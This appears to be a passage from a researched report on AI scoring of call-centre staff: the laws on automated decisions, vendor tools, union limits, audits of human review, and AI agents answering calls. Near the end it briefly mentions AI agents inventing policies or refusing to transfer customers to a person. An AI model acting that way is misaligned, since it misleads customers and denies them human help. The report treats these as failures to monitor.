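The text mostly supports the second firm. It authorises the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce the act, and contains no similar clause for employees. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that amendments in a Senate committee removed the private right of action. But one clause of the final text lists an employee among those who "may recover a penalty", which gives the first firm's view some support. Most likely, an employee can receive a penalty, for example after complaining to the Commissioner, but can't bring an ordinary lawsuit under the act. The second firm adds that employees may be able to use the state's Private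 Attorneys General Act, which lets workers pursue some labour penalties on the state's behalf.

The size of the penalty is uncertain for a different reason. The act sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation but doesn't define a single violation. If each employee counted as one violation, a centre with 100 handlers could face a penalty of up to $50,000. If each analysed call counted, one handler who takes 400 calls a month could account for up to $200,000 a month.

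The UK has no equivalent ban, although the ICO warned organisations in 2022 about the risk of discrimination from immature emotion-analysis technology. The sentiment scores that affect some UK call handlers' pay are therefore not illegal in themselves. An employer would still have to justify them under data protection law, and under equality law if the scores disadvantaged workers with a disability or from a particular ethnic background.

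### How heavily a decision may rest on a score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a poor basis at work, because employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

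An extra coaching session probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, even if the decision is fully automated, but dismissal clearly is. A written warning is harder to classify. A first warning that expires after six months may have little effect, but there is a good argument that a warning is significant if it costs the handler a bonus or leaves her one step from dismissal.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for employers to escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody approve each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because the bank decided whether to lend.

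The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that people might otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the agency could refuse to explain a decision it hadn't made and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

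The SCHUFA case resembles one in which a supervisor has formal authority but the software has real authority. If supervisors turn nearly every flag into a fail without listening to the calls, an employee could argue that the decision was made when the software raised the flag. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA was an independent company that decided how to use people's data, whereas a vendor of scoring software usually processes data on the employer's instructions. A call handler would therefore normally bring a claim against the employer, which can't say that someone else made the decision.

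The court didn't say how often a bank must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself mean that review is careless, so an employer that wants to show that its supervisors make the decisions needs evidence of what they do with each flag.

The Commission reads the AI Act in a similar way. Its draft guidelines say the Act covers a decision about the terms of work if AI makes it, or if a person formally makes it but "significantly relies" on the AI. In one example, a ride-hailing platform adjusts drivers' pay automatically. People formally oversee the system, but the algorithm sets pay in practice and appeals rarely change the result.

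In the UK, the rules still depend on whether a human was involved in a decision, but employers may now generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. This changed in February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or union membership. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

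EU law may also become less strict. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to Article 22. A year later, Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec reported that negotiations were continuing.

In California, the requirement for human involvement depends on how much an employer relies on an automated decision system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If the output plays a smaller part, the act requires no corroboration. A quality score or flag counts as output if the employer uses it to help make such a decision.

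The act doesn't define "primarily", and how the word is read could decide many disputes. Without the flag, the supervisor would never have opened the call with the missed disclosure, so in one sense the warning depends entirely on the software. But if she listened to the whole call and based the warning on what she heard, she relied mainly on the recording. The second reading is more sensible, because it gives employers a reason to check flagged calls. But it would also let an employer who looked only briefly at the transcript claim that the software had played a small part.

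A procedural rule limits this risk. Once a worker shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the act. This will be hard for an employer that has no record of what its supervisor checked.

SB 947 covers much less than the bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The earlier bill would have applied to almost all employment decisions, including evaluations, promotions and work assignments, and to independent contractors as well as employees. It would also have required employers to notify workers before using such a system. Newsom objected that the notification requirements were too broad.

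The two bills also treat customers' opinions differently. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, the earlier bill would have restricted heavy reliance on customer ratings. SB 947 names online customer reviews as something an employer may use to corroborate a decision.

The narrower act doesn't mention coaching or bonuses, so a supervisor may send a handler to a coaching session because the software recommended it, and a handler can lose a bonus without any disciplinary decision. The act also doesn't define "disciplinary", so people could dispute whether it covers a compulsory "improvement plan" that ends in dismissal if the handler's scores don't rise. Courts should look at the consequences of such a plan rather than its name, but the act doesn't require them to.

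### What the reviewer has to do

In guidelines on Article 22 from 2017 and 2018, European data protection regulators said that human oversight has to be meaningful rather than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said a specialist team had investigated the cases by hand. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than "purely symbolic". Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

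In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how its automated decisions used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". These rulings are important for contact centres because the court examined what the review team did, not just whether one existed. But Dutch appeal rulings don't bind courts in other countries, and losing an account and the income from it is more serious than most warnings.

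The EU has since written the requirement into law for platform companies. A directive that member states had to implement by 2 December 2026 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. Most call handlers work for companies that aren't labour platforms, so the directive doesn't cover them.

SB 947 describes the reviewer's task more concretely than Article 22. The reviewer has to corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The reviewer's conclusion is therefore binding, so the reviewer has more real authority than many supervisors have over a monthly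 score.

The first law firm in the National Law Review says that a manager who only reads a dashboard score and signs off hasn't corroborated the score. It advises employers to compare the output with at least one other source. That is good advice, but the act doesn't strictly require another source, because the data behind the output can be enough. For a call, that data might include the software's transcript, which can be wrong, so the reviewer should listen to the recording instead.

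Listening to the calls behind warnings takes little time because warnings are much rarer than scores. A centre that issued ten warnings a month, each over one call, would need less than two hours to hear all ten calls at Nashville's average of 11.5 minutes a call.

Corroboration can't expose a targeted search of one worker's past calls, though, because the mistakes found may all be real, and SB 947 doesn't require a comparison with colleagues. The act does forbid an employer to use such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and to punish them for it, but this ban would help only if the worker could show that this was the reason for the search.

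Under SB 947, an employer that relied primarily on the software must tell the employee so in a separate written notice, confirm that a person corroborated the output and name someone to contact. If she asks, it must also give her a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. An employer that relied less on the software has none of these duties. Similarly, the GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic behind a decision mainly where the decision is automated. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that this explanation must be intelligible and describe how the company actually used the person's data.

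A worker can thus learn less about the software when a human genuinely reviews the decision. The AI Act will close part of this gap for high-risk systems. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the AI's role in it, even if a human made the decision. The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. However, reviewers who know about automation bias can still defer to the software.

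In the UK, the safeguards for a significant automated decision are similar to those in the GDPR. The employer has to tell the worker about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The employer can provide these safeguards after the decision, so it could lawfully let software issue some warnings and involve a person only when a worker asks.

SB 947 leaves California's separate privacy rules in place. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that the state's privacy agency must regulate people's rights over automated decisions. Under the agency's rules, which apply to larger businesses from January 2027, a decision involves a human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This is among the clearest legal definitions of a reviewer's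 task. The rules also cover pay and bonuses, so they fill part of the gap in SB 947.

### One flag and one warning

The missed disclosure in the table shows how much the outcome depends on what the supervisor does. The software reports that a handler never mentioned the right to cancel, and she receives a warning serious enough to count as a significant decision. A careful supervisor listens to the recording, looks for an earlier call or an email containing the terms, and asks the handler what happened. The table treats each law as if it were already in force.

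| | The software issues the warning | A supervisor approves it without listening | A supervisor checks carefully and confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably treated as automated | Not an automated decision |
| **UK rules** | Generally allowed with safeguards | Probably treated as automated, so safeguards apply | Not an automated decision |
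| **California's SB 947** | Unlawful | Unlawful if the supervisor relied solely or primarily on the flag | Lawful, with a written notice if reliance was primarily on the flag |

The AI Act's classification is the same in every column because it depends on the software's purpose. The quality of the review still matters under the Act, since an employer whose supervisors never listen would struggle to show that it oversees the system properly.

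If the careful supervisor finds an email that gave the customer the terms, the flag is at best incomplete. SB 947 would then forbid the employer from basing a warning on the flag. In Europe, the handler could ask the employer to correct her record, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. UK data protection law gives her the same right. The compliance team would have to decide separately whether the email met the firm's legal duty to the customer.

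A different flag could change the result. If the software reported that the handler had *sounded* dismissive when she explained the right to cancel, and had inferred this from her voice, an EU employer might have broken the ban on emotion recognition before the supervisor opened the call. The employer could argue that "dismissive" describes a manner of speaking rather than an emotion, but that argument would be much harder to make if the software labelled her "irritated".

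The employer could also skip the warning and let the failed item lower the handler's monthly average, which might cost her a £100 bonus. SB 947 would probably not apply. Under the GDPR and the UK rules, she would have to show that losing the bonus affected her significantly, which is easier if it happens every month. In all these places, an employer may therefore face fewer questions about a pay formula that no one checks than about a single written warning.

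## How organisations set and check the boundary

The law leaves many details to employers, such as who may change a score and whether an unchecked score counts towards a bonus. Surveys give a fair idea of how many employers use software to manage staff, but little evidence of how often the software makes the decisions.

### How common each arrangement is

For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), researchers surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to sanctioning poor performance. The table shows the share whose firms had adopted such tools. The first three rows come from a short summary of the results, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, and the last from TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). (TUAC represents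 trade unions at the OECD.)

| What the software does | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructs workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitors workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitors conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% | 8% |

The European figure for monitoring conversations is far below the 81 per cent of UK call-centre workers who reported constant voice recording, but the OECD surveyed many kinds of firms, most of which don't run contact centres.

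These figures don't show how often software decides without a manager, because they include tools that only partly automate a task. The third row would include both a firm whose dashboard displays a score and a firm whose software cuts a bonus. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) conclude that most current systems assist managers or make proposals for them to approve. This conclusion is plausible but rests on earlier research and interviews. The OECD survey offers a little indirect support. Across the six countries, 23 per cent of firms had tools to reward good performance and only 14 per cent had tools to sanction poor performance, so employers seem more cautious about using software to punish people.

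In a 2024 survey used in Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 19 per cent of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance. Other surveys from the same year give very different results because their questions and respondents differ. De Micheli and colleagues report that 51.3 per cent of workers in one EU survey said their workplace used algorithmic management, while 14.5 per cent of firms in another said they used it. Denmark ranks first in one survey of workers and below average in another. None of these figures is a good guide to how many contact centres have a person approve each score.

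Nearly 90 per cent of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one measure to govern these tools, most often guidelines. Yet 28 per cent of those who used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. About 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers, but according to TUAC they mainly consulted managers.

### Purposes, permissions and pay rules

An employer can start by writing down what each kind of monitoring is for. Services Australia's *Quality Contact Standards* include a script for telling callers that staff may record or monitor the call "for quality, coaching, security and integrity purposes". This gives callers reasonable notice, but it limits the employer only weakly because few uses of a recording would clearly fall outside those purposes. An employer can set a stronger limit by also listing what it won't do. In Genesys' *Feedback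 Wanted* (2025), a discussion among users of Genesys contact-centre software, one customer said its AI ethics policy forbids any use of AI to evaluate co-workers' behaviour.

Software permissions can enforce a written limit. In Webex's product, administrators switch on sentiment analysis separately for each queue of callers, so a firm could leave it off for recently bereaved customers. But an administrator can also switch it on in a minute. The written rule should therefore name someone, other than the administrator, who has to agree to a change.

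Pay and disciplinary rules then determine how scores can affect a handler. An obvious rule is to count only scores confirmed by a person towards a bonus, but this can base the bonus on a small sample. If supervisors confirm ten of a handler's 400 calls, her bonus depends partly on which ten they happen to check. If those ten are the calls that the software flagged, they will also make her look worse than she is.

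A better rule uses a random sample to correct the software's average:

*Corrected average = software's average for all calls + average of (supervisor's score − software's score) in the sample*

If the software gives a handler an average score of 84, and a supervisor scores 30 random calls an average of four points higher than the software did, the corrected average is 88. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the corrected average is about 1.8 points. Using the supervisor's 30 scores alone would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, if scores for single calls have a standard deviation of 12. The software adds little precision unless the differences vary much less from call to call. If their standard deviation were 4 points, the standard error would fall to about 0.7.

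### What the software permits

Product documentation shows what employers can do with these systems, though not what they choose to do.

In Webex's product, supervisors and quality managers with the right permissions can change an AI-generated score after reading the model's justification. Webex instructs them to confirm the score against the recording and transcript before finalising it, but its instructions do not describe any approval required before a score reaches the performance dashboard. The employer can set a minimum score for a section such as compliance. A score below that minimum triggers an alert icon, and one failed section fails the whole evaluation.

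The product also scores a transferred call as a whole and assigns the score to the last person who handled it. If one handler sells a service without mentioning the right to cancel and then transfers the customer, the colleague who finishes the call can get the fail. A supervisor can see this by opening the call, but not from the dashboard alone.

Genesys' *Agent auto complete form type* describes a form for which the software answers every question, submits the evaluation "without human review" and lists the evaluator as "Virtual Supervisor". The employer has to choose a default answer for each question in case the software doesn't find one, and the person who sets up the form makes that choice once for thousands of calls. Missing evidence of a disclosure can therefore become a fail or a pass, depending on whether the default is "no" or "yes".

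Staff may have no way to challenge an automated score. In *Release Automated agent scoring evaluations*, Argeson asked other Genesys users how to release the automatic results to call handlers. Another user, who had tested the feature, replied that handlers didn't receive the results and couldn't contest them. Genesys confirmed in its *WEM Advisory Webinars Series* (May 2026) that it didn't yet release automatic evaluations to handlers. It allows up to five disputes on each evaluation that handlers can dispute.

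GoTo, another supplier, now lets supervisors approve or discard AI evaluations. GoTo's *Spotlight on AI Quality Management and introducing scoring improvements* says that customers previously couldn't tell which evaluations a person had reviewed, and that unwanted evaluations still counted in the dashboard's overall figures. Managers who used those figures could have honestly believed that people had checked them. A new filter lets firms exclude unapproved scores. According to GoTo's *Use AI quality management*, only someone with the supervisor role can modify and approve an evaluation.

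Google's supervisor assist monitors calls as they happen instead of scoring them afterwards. According to Google Cloud's *User guide*, the employer defines rules based on sentiment scores or an AI coach, and the software alerts a supervisor when a conversation matches one. The employer therefore decides what counts as an emergency. A rule based on negative sentiment will flag many customers who are angry about a bill, and may miss someone who calmly says they don't want to live any more.

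### What unions and works councils have negotiated

An employer can rewrite its own policy but usually needs the union's consent to change a collective agreement. O'Brady, the call-centre researcher, told Isaacs that one union agreement forbids managers from using keyword searches to track calls. Such a clause makes it harder for a manager to search for a particular worker's past mistakes.

It also has a drawback. If a firm discovers that some customers were never told about their right to cancel, a keyword search is the quickest way to find the others. Employers in regulated industries have a particularly good reason to want to run such searches, and Eurofound notes that regulatory compliance may drive some algorithmic management in finance and transport. A narrower clause could let the compliance team search every call to help customers, but require handlers' names to be hidden and bar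 managers from using the results for discipline.

In some German and Italian cases O'Brady's team studied, managers are allowed to monitor teams but not individuals. O'Brady says managers often agree with this limit because it encourages professionalism and reduces the costs of unhealthy work. Employers elsewhere resist giving unions more rights, which O'Brady attributes partly to workplace culture.

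Team figures protect workers from being singled out, but they can hide someone who needs help. Suppose 11 members of a team each miss a disclosure on 2 per cent of calls and the twelfth misses it on 20 per cent. The team's rate is 3.5 per cent, which looks like a slight problem that everyone shares. The centre could show each handler her own rate privately and show the supervisor only the team's rate, though this works only if the twelfth handler acts on hers.

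*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compares contact centres at two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. In both, worker representatives protected employees' privacy and their discretion over their work when the companies used remote monitoring and workforce-management software. Their power came from different sources: co-determination rights, the enforcement of data protection law, and established structures for cooperation with management. In Germany, co-determination means that an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

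Doellgast told Greco (2023) that legal rights are crucial for giving workers a say in how employers use technology, and that countries can provide those rights in different ways. The two companies are similar, which strengthens this argument because differences in their business are less likely to explain the results. But two cases can't show how much a given clause reduces stress or unfair discipline. That would require data from before and after the clause took effect, preferably with a comparable workplace that didn't adopt it.

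### Four events in one contact centre

A single rule such as "a manager always decides" works badly for some events. The table shows one possible arrangement for a bank's contact centre.

| | Missed disclosure | Low empathy score | Caller mentions self-harm | Suspected fraud by a call handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the AI may analyse** | Transcripts of sales calls and records of emailed terms | The transcript, but not the sound of the voice | The live transcript of every call | Transcripts and logs of who opened which account |
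| **Who sees the flag** | A QA analyst, then the supervisor and compliance team if the analyst confirms it | The call handler | The call handler and the duty supervisor, immediately | Two named investigators outside the handler's team |
| **Who decides** | The compliance team for the customer, the supervisor for the handler | The handler, who can ask for coaching | The handler or the duty supervisor, either of whom can call for help | A senior manager, after hearing the handler |
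| **What evidence they need** | The recording and any earlier calls or emails | None for a private prompt | The caller's words or a reasonable worry | The recording, the account logs and the handler's explanation |
| **How to appeal** | A second analyst scores the call without seeing the result, before payday | The handler dismisses the prompt and the centre keeps no record | The caller can complain, and the handler can ask for a review of any criticism | A hearing before a manager who took no part in the investigation |

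The missed disclosure has two decision-makers because the customer may need a letter even if the handler did nothing wrong. The software's setup matters as much as the review. Calabrio's *Manage forms for AI evaluation* gives an example in which the software looks for any one of five approved phrases about a credit offer, including "Terms and conditions apply". A handler who used that phrase about a different product would pass. Calabrio also lets employers score a whole section or form as zero if one question is failed, so a handler who made the disclosure in her own words could get zero for the whole form. An exact-match rule is easy to audit, but the analyst should check some passes as well as the fails.

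Only the handler sees the low empathy score, because even trained people disagree when they judge empathy. If the bank later wants supervisors to see these scores, it should treat that as a new use and ask staff again.

When a caller mentions self-harm, the handler acts before the bank reviews the call, rather than after, because someone could die while the bank waits for evidence. The supervisor should help, for instance by calling an ambulance while the handler keeps talking. Services Australia already scores its staff on whether they recognise and refer risks such as family violence or threats to a child. A bank that scores its staff in a similar way should make clear that a good referral counts for more than any item about call length.

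Suspected fraud needs the strictest rule about who sees the flag. The handler's supervisor might be involved, might warn the handler by accident, or might never trust an innocent handler again. A fraud flag also needs evidence from a second source. Suppose the software flags 118 handlers across a large group of banks, and 18 of them are guilty. Investigators then check whether each handler opened customers' accounts without a call to explain it, which 60 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent have done. About 11 guilty handlers and one innocent one remain, so the share who are guilty rises from 15 to over 90 per cent. Somebody should still ask these 12 for an explanation, and the check misses about seven guilty handlers. Asking another language model to read the same transcripts would help much less than checking account access.

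### Checking whether people really decide

Rules about who decides have little effect if reviewers approve whatever they see. An override rate can't show whether they do, because it also depends on how often the software is wrong. A vendor's accuracy figure can likewise depend on both the software's errors and how well reviewers catch them. Genesys' *Automated scoring options in evaluation forms* explains that the software calculates its "rolling accuracy" from how often people edit its answers. If it were wrong on 12 per cent of questions and reviewers corrected its answers on only 2 per cent of questions, it would appear to be 98 per cent accurate.

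**Blind re-scoring** detects anchoring. The centre hides the software's score on a random half of the calls until the supervisor has entered her own. Suppose supervisors disagree with the software on 3 per cent of items when they can see its answers and on 12 per cent when they can't. The difference would show that seeing the answers changes supervisors' conclusions, and a third person could then listen to the disputed passages to decide who was right. If the supervisors would have reviewed these calls anyway, most of the extra time is the third person's. Otherwise, reviewing 100 calls takes about 19 hours at Nashville's average of 11.5 minutes each.

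**Planted errors** measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A centre could give reviewers 40 verdicts it knows are wrong. If they catch 30, their true catch rate is probably between 60 and 86 per cent, so 40 is enough to detect a team that approves everything but not to rank individual supervisors. The errors should resemble the software's real ones. People usually caught mixed-up digits in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so a test made up of those would overstate how well reviewers perform.

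The centre has to remove every planted verdict before it can reach a real handler's file. It should also tell supervisors that it uses planted errors, but not which ones. A secret test might measure their normal behaviour more accurately, but supervisors who found out would have good reason to resent it. If knowing about the test makes them more careful, that is a further benefit.

**Reviewing unflagged calls** is the only one of these checks designed to find what the software missed. If reviewers listen to 300 random unflagged calls and find no breach, the centre can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of unflagged calls contain one. The review takes 57.5 hours. It is useful for detecting common failures but gives weak assurance about rare ones, because a rate below 1 per cent could still mean nearly 90 calls with breaches among 9,000 unflagged calls.

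The centre can find more breaches by reviewing calls that the software nearly flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls, moving from the high threshold to the middle one added 416 flags, 20 of them correct. If the centre uses the high threshold, reviewing 100 of those 416 calls would find about five breaches. Reviewers still need some random calls to have a chance of finding the ten breaches below the middle threshold. They should also listen to calls that led to a complaint.

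**Logged reasons** show what a reviewer relied on. The centre should ask for a reason when she confirms a flag as well as when she rejects it, so that both take similar effort. Choosing from a short list might take 20 seconds per flag, or just over three hours for 585 flags. Reasons such as "customer had the terms by email" are useful because the software couldn't have supplied them from the transcript. A hundred identical reasons are a warning sign, though the reviewer may have had a hundred similar calls. Genesys' audit trail shows who viewed an interaction and who completed an evaluation. A log like this can reveal that a supervisor confirmed a fail without opening the recording, but it can't prove that she listened to a recording she opened.

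**Tracking appeals** finds mistakes that matter to call handlers. The centre should record what share of appeals succeed, how long they take and which scorecard items they concern. Tracking will miss undeserved passes, which nobody appeals, and errors too small to be worth appealing. A low number of appeals can mean that scores are fair or that handlers are afraid to complain. A sudden rise in appeals after the centre changes its software is more informative than a low number.

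After a successful appeal, somebody should also check for the same error elsewhere. Genesys told customers that correcting an AI answer doesn't train its model, and that a correction usually means the question or its help text needs adjusting. If a supervisor corrects one handler's score but doesn't change the question, the software may make the same mistake on the next call.

Listening to 100 calls for blind re-scoring and 100 unflagged ones takes about 38 hours a month, roughly a tenth of the time Nashville's reviewers needed for their old manual sample. Deciding who should do the checks is harder. Supervisors shouldn't test themselves, and the manager who bought the software has an interest in good results.

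### How the boundary moves

An arrangement can pass every check in its first month and fail a year later without anyone changing the rules. Suppose a policy requires a supervisor to review every flag, and she has ten hours a week to do it. With 50 flags, she has 12 minutes for each, enough to hear an average call. If the centre adds scorecard items and takes more calls, and the number of flags grows to 200, she has three minutes for each under the same policy.

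A centre can prevent this by setting a minimum review time and deciding beforehand what happens when reviewers don't have enough time to meet it. It could raise the threshold for less serious items, bring in more reviewers, or let unreviewed flags lapse. Each option has drawbacks, but someone accountable would choose between them, instead of leaving each supervisor to decide alone when busy.

Scores can also gain new uses as the software changes. Genesys' *New Virtual Supervisor Automated Evaluation features that automates evaluation generation* (2025) announced that employers could set rules to trigger evaluations as soon as calls end. In May 2026, Genesys told customers that its reports on handlers' evaluations left out these automatic scores. It added that customers could already pull the data into their own dashboards, and that it planned to offer reporting by team and individual. An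 employer who promised staff that the scores wouldn't affect their performance reviews would therefore be safer putting that in a written rule than relying on the scores' absence from the reports, which a software update could end.

Webex's product already uses quality results in an AI tool that recommends what to coach and in reports that compare agents and teams. To control how the scores are used, a centre can list every report that includes them and who receives it, and require the same approval for a new use as for the original one. The centre should also label each exported score to show whether a person has confirmed it. For an average, it can give the number of calls that people checked, such as 12 of 400.

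### When an AI agent takes the call

Many calls that contact centres monitor no longer involve a human handler. According to Webex (2026), its quality software provides the same performance metrics for AI agents as for people. This makes comparison easy, but the same scorecard may not suit both. A scorecard for AI agents needs extra items, such as whether the agent invented a policy or refused to pass the customer to a person.

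An AI agent has no wages, career or privacy to protect, so an employer can examine everything it does without the objections a handler could raise. But the customer and any handler who takes over the call are still people. Limits on analysing customers' emotions or keeping their recordings are just as important when software answers the phone.

An AI agent's mistakes can also reach more customers than a handler's. A handler who misremembers a cancellation deadline can mislead at most the 400 or so customers she speaks to in a month. An AI agent with the wrong deadline in its instructions can mislead everyone who asks, but one correction can fix the problem for all later callers. Sampling is also more efficient with an AI agent. In a centre with 100 handlers, a random sample of 300 calls includes only about three from each, but if one AI agent handles all the calls, all 300 are evidence about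 the same system. That evidence loses much of its value when the supplier replaces the model or somebody rewrites the instructions, so the centre has to test again after each change.

A person can supervise an AI agent while the customer is still on the line. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes software that monitors conversations with AI agents and passes some to human supervisors. Cresta, another supplier, lets a supervisor guide the AI agent's next response, communicate with the customer through it or take over the conversation. It suggests a handover when, for example, a customer discussing a bill mentions a recent medical hardship. If a supervisor's words reach the customer through the AI agent, the record has to show who wrote them, or nobody can tell later whether the person or the software made a mistake.

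Live supervision works only if someone is free to step in. If an AI agent is handling 200 calls at once and 3 per cent trigger an alert, six customers need a person at the same time, and a supervisor can speak to only one. The AI agent therefore needs a safe default for the other five, such as transferring them to a staffed queue or stopping before it makes a payment. Google also promotes its tool for spotting sales opportunities and transferring the customer to a sales agent. A centre that uses the tool for both supervision and sales should keep sales alerts out of the queue that supervisors watch for customers in distress.

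Besides stepping in on single calls, the duty supervisor should be able to stop the AI agent from answering questions about cancellation if, for example, it gives three customers in an hour the wrong deadline. The block should stay in place until somebody corrects the agent. If she had to wait until Monday for the software team, it could give hundreds more wrong answers. Stopping it sends more customers to human handlers and can lengthen waiting times, so she may hesitate if her manager judges her by those times.

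Handovers can make it unclear who is responsible for the result. If Webex's rule for transferred calls also applies when the first party is an AI agent, a handler who rescues a call the AI agent handled badly would receive the score for the whole call. Genesys said in 2025 that it planned to let customers evaluate a human agent, an AI agent or the whole interaction separately. A centre whose software can't do this should leave such calls out of the handler's average, especially since AI agents tend to pass on calls that have already gone wrong.
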